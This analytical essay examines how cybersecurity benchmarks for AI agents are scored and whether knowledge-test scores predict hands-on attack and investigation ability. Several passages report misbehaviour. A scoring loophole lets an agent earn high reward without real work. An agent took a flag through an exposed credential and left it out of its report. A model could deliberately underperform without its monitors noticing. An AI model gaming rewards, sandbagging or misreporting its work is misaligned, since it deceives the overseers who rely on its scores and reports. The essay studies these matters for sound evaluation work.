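*CyberClear* (2026), in which agents reconstruct the steps of an attack, combines partial credit with a penalty for unsupported claims. A fully correct step counts as 1. A step with a small error counts as 0.75, one that lacks something essential as 0.50, and one that is only just recognisable as 0.25. With *T* as the total of these credits,

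F1 = 2*T*/(steps in the answer key + steps in the agent's answer)

If an attack has four steps, an agent might report five: two that are fully correct, one with a small error, one that is barely recognisable, and one that never happened. The credits are 1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.25 = 3, so the F1 is 6/9, or 0.67. Without the invented step, it would be 6/8, or 0.75. The judge may not give partial credit just because it is unsure, and one reported step can earn credit for two steps in the answer key only if it describes two separate actions.

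A benchmark can also make false accusations count for more than missed attacks. Anand and colleagues do this in the part of AuditBench that tests whether a model can detect an attack. They split long logs into pieces. A model gets a single success for an attack, however many pieces it flags, but every harmless piece it flags in a scenario without an attack counts as a separate false alarm. This suits teams that already have too many alerts to handle.

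Mistakes matter more when the agent can act on its conclusions. *OpenSec* (2026) lets agents contain an attack, for example by cutting off a machine, and scores these actions instead of the report. Its reward penalizes containing the wrong thing but not failing to contain the right one. Under such a rule, an agent that can't decide between Mensah and Lindqvist scores best by locking neither account, and the attacker keeps sending invoices. *OpenSec* acknowledges that its total reward isn't enough to decide whether an agent is ready for use. The right balance between these two errors depends on the organization. Locking a salesperson's account for an hour is a nuisance, but shutting down the wrong server in a hospital could be worse than the attack.

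### Charging for queries and allowing other routes

Neither ExCyTIn-Bench nor CTI-REALM deducts points for queries. Wu and colleagues report turns and costs next to the reward, and CTI-REALM's querying checkpoint favours agents that run more queries. Deducting points for each query would discourage aimless searching. If a right answer earns 1 point and each query subtracts 0.05, another query is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of being right by more than five percentage points. An agent that can't choose between Mensah and Lindqvist should therefore look up the devices, but one that is already 97% sure should stop, even if a last check might prevent a serious mistake.

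The number of queries is also a poor measure of expense. GLM-5.3-flash ran nearly twice as many queries per task as Claude Opus 5 (11.7 against 6.3), but its whole run cost about $2, compared with about $50 for Opus 5. A penalty per query would have counted more heavily against the much cheaper model. Reporting the cost separately, as Garg and colleagues do, lets readers decide how much it matters.

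Scoring the process also risks punishing good work that the test-setter didn't expect. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* advises developers of coding agents to avoid a rigid sequence of tools in complex tasks, because a model may take an unexpected but correct path. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), which covers diagnosing faults in cloud systems rather than attacks, tries to score the process less rigidly by giving equal credit for different pieces of evidence that establish the same fact, and for independent steps taken in a different order. It also assesses efficiency.

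That approach needs a much more complete answer key, which is hard to write. In CTI-REALM, Garg and colleagues found 16 cases in which the reference query for a table returned nothing. In nine of these, the table did contain traces of the attack, but the query had missed them. Some tables also contain copies of events from other tables, so an agent could find the same evidence somewhere the key doesn't list.

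### Rewards used for training

Microsoft and Wu et al. both suggest using their rewards to train agents. Partial credit is attractive for this because an agent that always scores zero gives training nothing to reinforce. But training reinforces any behavior that earns a reward, including tricks the test's designers didn't intend.

Loopholes in CTI-REALM's scoring could earn an agent 0.725, close to the highest score of any model that Garg and colleagues tested. The agent could get 0.225 without understanding the attack by inspecting all 12 tables (0.10), reciting every technique (0.075) and running two trivial queries (0.05). The F1 of the pasted rows is worth another 0.50, and a single matching row is enough to earn all of it. The scorer doesn't run the query, so it would even accept an invented row that fits the patterns. Garg and colleagues describe these gaps but don't report models deliberately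 exploiting them. Still, an agent trained on this reward for long enough could well discover some of these shortcuts.

Scoring the executed query would close the most valuable loophole. Developers can also train on a different reward from the score they publish, so that an agent that has learned to exploit the reward still has to do well on the published score. Feedback during a test creates a smaller version of the same problem, since an agent could adjust its answers until its score goes up. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) limits this by returning scores only every 30 minutes.

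### The case for pass-or-fail marking

Given these complications, pass-or-fail marking has several advantages. Checking a flag requires no weights, judge model or reference route, and an agent gains nothing by appearing to make progress. The result is also often what people need to know. A company can't use a detection rule that detects nothing, however well the agent read the report. A model that completes four fifths of a break-in may still fail to get in, which matters to someone assessing how dangerous it is. For that person, o1-preview's 46.8% on Cybench's subtasks would be a very misleading estimate of how often it captured a flag.

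Pass-or-fail marking can be wrong. Anthropic found that some successful submissions had been marked as failures in its earlier Cybench results. Pass-or-fail marking also gives the same credit to a sound investigation as to a correct answer that rests on a lucky assumption, as in GPT-4o's investigation of the inbox rule.

Partial credit is most useful for diagnosing failures and for comparing models on tasks that hardly any of them can finish. Cybench was right to report flags and subtasks separately. A total such as CTI-REALM's combines the two, so a score of 0.35 could mean either perfect preparation with a useless rule or poor preparation with a rule that works about half the time.

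## Does a high knowledge score predict success at hands-on work?

A high knowledge score only weakly predicts success at hands-on work, at least among strong models. Models within a point of each other on a knowledge test can differ threefold in how many practice systems they break into. A low score is more informative, because a model with no knowledge of what a sign-in log records probably can't investigate one. But a low score can also result from a refusal or a marking error, and a model that lacks a fact may be able to look it up.

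### What would count as evidence

Percentages from knowledge tests and hands-on tests aren't on a common scale, though researchers often compare them to argue that models can't apply what they know. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) contrasts GPT-4o's 87.83% on CTFKnow's multiple-choice questions with the 19.5% of capture-the-flag challenges it solved. Blind guessing earns 25% on the first test and practically nothing on the second, and both scores depend on how hard the questions or challenges are. A different pair of tests can reverse the result. GPT-5 scored 53.2% on CyberCertBench's questions about Fortinet products and 58% on a set of basic capture-the-flag challenges, but this doesn't show that it is better at doing security work than at knowing about it.

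A correlation across models is better evidence, because it doesn't require a common scale. If models with higher knowledge scores also solve more challenges, a knowledge score helps to predict success, whatever the two averages are. In the audit of eight benchmarks, a single component accounted for 95.25% of the variation, but none of those benchmarks was interactive, so the result doesn't show whether knowledge scores predict success at hands-on work.

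Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that knowledge causes success. Ji and colleagues found that models with better general abilities also knew more about capture-the-flag techniques, so general ability could be raising both knowledge scores and hands-on performance. To test whether knowledge itself helps, researchers would have to give a model the facts it lacks and see whether it then completes more tasks.

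Correlations are also hard to measure when the best models have nearly the same knowledge score. Suppose six models take both kinds of test, with these results in per cent:

| Model | Knowledge questions | Hands-on tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 5 |
| B | 70 | 20 |
| C | 87 | 40 |
| D | 88 | 30 |
| E | 89 | 45 |
| F | 90 | 35 |

The correlation is 0.94 across all six models but exactly zero across C, D, E and F. The two weak models account for nearly all of the high correlation, and the one-point differences among the other four are too small to mean much. A study of only the strongest models could therefore find no correlation even if knowledge matters a great deal, while one that includes very weak models could find a high correlation that doesn't help in choosing between C and F.

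### The CAIBench comparison

The best-known claim of a gap between knowledge and ability comes from Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*. Most of them work at Alias Robotics, which also makes two of the tested models, alias0 and alias1. CAIBench combines more than 10,000 test items in five categories: knowledge questions, capture-the-flag challenges, practice networks, contests between teams of agents, and the handling of personal data. The abstract reports about 70% success on the knowledge questions and 20–40% in the contests, and concludes that knowing about security doesn't imply being able to attack or defend.

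The 20–40% is the share of machines that a model won against another model, not a success rate in the ordinary sense. In each contest, two teams ran the same vulnerable services on ten machines for 20 minutes. Each team had one agent to attack and one to defend, and earned points for capturing the other team's flags and for keeping its own services running. Against GPT-5, alias1 won on two machines, drew on four and lost on four. Against Claude Sonnet 4, it won on three, drew on five and lost on two.

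A team's win rate depends on its opponent. Two perfect teams that drew on every machine would both score 0%. With draws on 40% of the machines, the two teams' win rates must average 30%, however good or bad the teams are. The match records show few successful attacks and many services that failed or misbehaved, which supports the claim that the agents played poorly. But the win rate doesn't measure how poorly they played, and it can't be compared with a score of 70% on an exam.

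The scores of individual models are more useful. Only four models have results for both the knowledge questions and Cybench. These are some of their scores, in per cent:

| Model | SecEval | CyberMetric | Matching CVEs to CWEs | Basic challenges | Cybench | Practice networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| alias1 | 72 | 89 | 74 | 67 | 31 | 50 |
| GPT-5 | 70 | 87 | 61 | 58 | 28 | 60 |
| alias0 | 78 | 88 | 74 | 67 | 14 | 30 |
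| Qwen3-32B | 71 | 88 | 63 | 45 | 10 | not reported |

Qwen3-32B scored one point below alias1 on CyberMetric but solved a third as many Cybench challenges. GPT-5 scored lowest on all three knowledge tests in the table but did best on the practice networks.

Four models are far too few to measure a correlation reliably. The correlation between CyberMetric and Cybench is 0.12, and between SecEval and Cybench it is −0.40, but changing one model's score could change either figure a lot. The CyberMetric scores also range only from 87% to 89%, as close together as those of models C to F in the invented example. The table is good evidence that models with the same knowledge score can differ greatly at hands-on work, but it can't show how much knowledge matters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have been a useful fifth case because it did best on both sets of challenges (75% and 46%), but it has no knowledge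 scores.

Some of the difference between models may come from the harness. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) reports that adding an agent harness improved a model's results more than moving to the next generation of models did. CAIBench also reports a large effect, with alias1 and its harness scoring 2.6 times as many points as the next best combination. That figure is inflated because it compares alias1's best scores from four matches with scores that its opponents earned in one match each. In the match against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, alias1 took about 57% of the points, roughly 1.3 times its opponent's share.

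Sanz-Gómez and colleagues describe the gap between knowledge and practice as a fundamental limitation of current AI architectures. About six months later, Claude Mythos Preview solved every Cybench challenge it was given, so their description now looks wrong for that benchmark. CyberMetric scores would have been little help in predicting this improvement, because they were already at 89% and could rise by only 11 points, while the best Cybench result rose from 46% to 100%.

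### Filling the gaps in a model's knowledge

Wang and colleagues came closer to testing the cause. Their CSEBenchmark has 11,050 multiple-choice questions on 345 knowledge points, which are small topics such as a network protocol or a forensic tool. They took the topics from three public guides to what a security expert should learn. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the questions, and people spent 772 hours checking and correcting them.

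GPT-4o scored highest of the 12 models, with 85.4%. It got about 95% of the factual and conceptual questions right but only 82% of the procedural ones, which ask about the steps for doing something. The models were weakest on specialised tools and uncommon commands. This suggests another reason why a model might do well on an exam but badly at a task. The exam score is an average, so it can be high even if the model lacks the particular knowledge that the task needs. A larger model won't necessarily have that knowledge either. Llama-3.1-8B got full marks on tcpdump, a tool for recording network traffic, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B did poorly on it.

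The researchers then tried to repair the gaps in four models, using two tests of spotting vulnerabilities in code and CTIBench's task of matching CVEs to CWE types. The experiment had four steps:

1. Each model took the three tests, and the researchers recorded its wrong answers.
2. They took the knowledge points on which that model had scored below 90% in CSEBenchmark, and put the questions and correct answers into a database.
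3. They searched the database for the five most relevant entries and added them to the prompt.
4. The model tried again, but only on the items it had got wrong.

The table gives the number of errors before and after, with the share corrected:

| Model | VulDetectBench (code) | SecLLMHolmes (code) | Matching CVEs to CWEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 495 → 108 (78%) | 65 → 45 (31%) | 758 → 701 (8%) |
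| Llama-3.1-8B | 373 → 59 (84%) | 59 → 44 (25%) | 434 → 370 (15%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 439 → 311 (29%) | 66 → 50 (24%) | 350 → 315 (10%) |
| GPT-4o | 405 → 343 (15%) | 73 → 55 (25%) | 248 → 226 (9%) |

The "up to 84%" improvement in the abstract is the share of its errors that one small model corrected on one test, VulDetectBench (314 of 373). The test has 1,000 code samples, so the model's accuracy rose from 62.7% to at most 94.1%. The true figure could be lower, because the extra material might have made the model get wrong some items it had first answered correctly, and the researchers didn't retest those. GPT-4o corrected between 9% and 25% of its errors.

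Retesting a model only on the questions it got wrong can make a useless change look effective. Suppose half of 1,000 code samples contain a flaw, and a model calls every sample safe. It makes 500 errors. If added text about flaws then leads it to call every sample unsafe, it corrects all 500. Its accuracy is still 50%, because it is now wrong about the safe samples. The published figures can't rule out a milder version of this. In one of the researchers' examples, an entry about a programming mistake in Go helped a model find a similar mistake in C++. The researchers treat this as useful knowledge, but the entry may also have worked as a hint that the code contained a flaw.

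A control group would help separate the two explanations. The researchers could have repeated every item, including those the model had answered correctly, with five entries of similar length on topics it already knew. If the model had then corrected just as many errors, missing knowledge would not have caused them.

The questions in all three tests also supply the code or description. The experiment suggests that missing knowledge causes some wrong answers, but it doesn't show that adding that knowledge would help an agent finish an investigation.

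*CTFusion* (2026) told agents to solve hands-on challenges by their own reasoning, without using anything they remembered about them. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash together solved 49 of 360 challenges without this instruction and 35 with it. *CTFusion* concludes that much of the original success probably came from remembering published solutions. If so, hands-on scores can partly measure memory, and could correlate with knowledge scores for that reason alone. But the instruction ruled out "any pre-trained knowledge", which may also have discouraged the agents from using ordinary security knowledge. Chance could also account for part of the difference.

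### Why agents fail

Scores can't show why an agent failed, so for *Watching Agents Work*, Koyalwar read the records of the failed runs. Koyalwar, a researcher at the security company ProjectDiscovery, presented the study at a conference in August 2026. The agents used Anthropic models up to Claude Opus 4.8 and four open-weight models, and had to break into 54 practice web applications without the source code or hints.

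Koyalwar read 54 failed runs. In 46 of them, the agent had attacked the right vulnerability but couldn't complete the attack. Only one failed because the agent hadn't found the vulnerability. One agent named the right vulnerability and technique three times in forty turns but did something else each time. Another worked out the whole attack but failed because of one wrongly formatted character. A third found the right server name in a file, then sent 24 requests in a row to a different server. The equivalent in the phishing case would be an agent that knows an unfamiliar device would distinguish Mensah's account from Lindqvist's but never looks up the devices.

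A multiple-choice test would probably not have predicted these failures, because the agents could have recognised the right technique in a list. *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (2025) reports a similar pattern in capture-the-flag challenges, where a judge model scored the agents' work. Successful runs scored higher overall, but only slightly differently from failed runs on understanding the vulnerability.

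Koyalwar concludes that the main obstacle is applying knowledge. That is convincing for strong models on these targets, but it may not apply to weaker ones. The open-weight models together solved 52 of the 54 applications and the Anthropic models solved 48, so models that lacked the basics were hardly represented. The conclusion also depends on what counts as knowledge. The wrongly formatted character could reflect a slip or a gap in procedural knowledge like those Wang and colleagues found.

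An agent can also fail at a task it is able to do, for example because the turn limit was too low or that attempt went badly. Researchers call this the elicitation gap. Koyalwar tried two ways of separating such failures from a lack of ability, and the results differed about fivefold. The share of challenges solved is therefore better read as a minimum estimate of the agent's ability.

A hands-on score can also overstate ability. Half of the successful runs didn't follow the intended route, and some took the flag from the test equipment instead of the target. In one run, the agent had the intended attack working by its sixth turn but then found an exposed credential and used that to get the flag. Its final report didn't mention the credential. Scoring errors like these would weaken the correlation between hands-on and knowledge scores even if the knowledge test were perfect.

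### Decisions about cyber risk

Before releasing a model, developers and governments want to know whether it could help someone carry out a serious attack. One cheap method is to test the model's knowledge of dangerous subjects. The best-known question set is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and academic partners released in 2024. It has 3,668 four-option questions, of which 1,987 are about cybersecurity and the rest about biology and chemistry. The questions cover related knowledge that someone would need to develop a weapon, so that publishing them would not reveal the dangerous information itself.

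Researchers mainly use WMDP to test unlearning, the removal of selected knowledge from a trained model. A successful method lowers the WMDP score to around 25%, the level of random guessing, and leaves scores on general exams almost unchanged. This is reasonable evidence that the model can no longer answer such questions, but it doesn't establish whether the model could still help with an attack.

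The leading developers' recent cybersecurity assessments rely mostly on hands-on tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports four tests of cyber capability. In all four, the model works on real software in a test environment rather than answering knowledge questions. ExploitBench, for example, uses 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' programs. It divides an attack into 16 achievements that a program can verify.

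Percentages from hands-on tests need to be interpreted as carefully as knowledge scores. Mythos 5.1 produced a full exploit in 98% of its trials on Anthropic's Firefox test but earned the top score on only 17 of roughly 830 starting points in OSS-Fuzz, or about 2%. The Firefox test supplies known crashes and leaves out some of the browser's defences, whereas OSS-Fuzz requires the model to find a vulnerability itself in fully patched software.

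OpenAI also bases its risk threshold on what a model can do. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines a model at the Critical level as one that can find unknown flaws and develop new ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. No score on an exam about vulnerabilities could establish that a model has this ability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which first warned that Astra might reach this level, cited internal evaluations and expert assessments. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, both hands-on tests. In ExploitGym, agents must turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits.

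The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on practice networks called cyber ranges. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 5 included such testing and five cyber benchmarks.

Hands-on tests can also become too easy. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that scores were close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Claude Mythos Preview. These benchmarks hid a large difference in the models' ability to develop exploits, which became clear only with newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Anthropic has dropped CyberGym, a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities, for the same reason.

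Assessments of biological risk still use knowledge questions, probably because testers can't safely let a model help someone build a biological weapon. A hands-on security test can be far less dangerous because the model can attack a copy of a browser on an isolated machine, though the 2026 incidents showed that the isolation can fail. For biological risk, Anthropic uses the Virology Capabilities Test, a multiple-choice test that includes images, alongside other automated tests and exercises in which experts work with the model.

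The results show that a high knowledge score establishes little on its own. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 out of 1 on the virology test, while human experts averaged 0.221. But experts who worked with the model found that some of its figures were guesses and some were off by a factor of ten or more. Biology experts gave it a median rating of 2 out of 4 for how much it helped, and Anthropic concluded that it couldn't replace a leading specialist. Like Koyalwar's study, this evidence distinguishes answering questions from carrying out a plan, though it comes from biology rather than security.

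### What a low score can rule out

A common compromise is to treat a low knowledge score as evidence that a model is incapable, but not a high score as evidence that it is capable. The reasoning is that a model can't do a task without the necessary facts, but may still fail when it has them.

Suppose 30 out of 100 models can carry out a certain kind of attack, and 27 of those 30 score high on a knowledge test. Of the 70 that can't, 48 also score high. A high score then raises the chance that a model can carry out the attack only from 30% to 36% (27 out of 75). A low score reduces it to 12% (3 out of 25), so the low score is much more informative.

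One reason a capable model can score low is that most knowledge tests don't let it look anything up, although an attacker's agent could do so. Well-designed search helped the models in CTIConnect a great deal. A score without tools is therefore a poor guide to what a model with a browser could do, even if the model has unlearned the answers to WMDP.

A determined user could also train an open-weight model further. To estimate the worst case before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained them to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The biology training included web browsing, and the cybersecurity training used capture-the-flag challenges. The trained models still did worse than OpenAI's o3. This result is more reassuring than a low score from the original models, because the researchers had tried to remove the obvious obstacles.

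Refusals can completely hide a model's ability. The public model Fable 5.1 has the same underlying network as Mythos 5.1, but when the cyber safeguards flag a request, most interfaces send it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Testing Fable 5.1's cyber skills through those interfaces would largely measure Opus 4.8, so Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off. In biology, it took several scores from an earlier version that lacked the usual training to refuse harmful requests, though even that version occasionally refused.

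A model might also do badly on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without its monitors noticing. This happened in tests that pushed the model to evade the monitors, so it isn't evidence that Astra's ordinary scores are too low. But as models get better at this, a low score becomes less reliable evidence that a model lacks the ability.

Marking faults can also make a score understate what a model knows. Qwen3.6 scored zero on RedSage-Bench because its responses were cut off. CSEBenchmark gave credit for a question only if the model answered correctly five times in each of four option orders, so a model could lose credit for something it knew if the software misread one of its 20 answers. A manual check found that the software had misread about 8% of the sampled responses.

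The test may also cover the wrong things. GPT-5 scored 13 points below alias1 at matching CVEs to CWEs in CAIBench but outperformed it on the practice networks, where knowing a weakness type's official number probably helps little.

Suppose problems like these caused a third of the high-scoring models in the invented example to score low instead. The low-scoring group would then contain 50 models, 12 of them capable. The chance that a low-scoring model is capable would double from 12% to 24%, not far below the 30% for all models.
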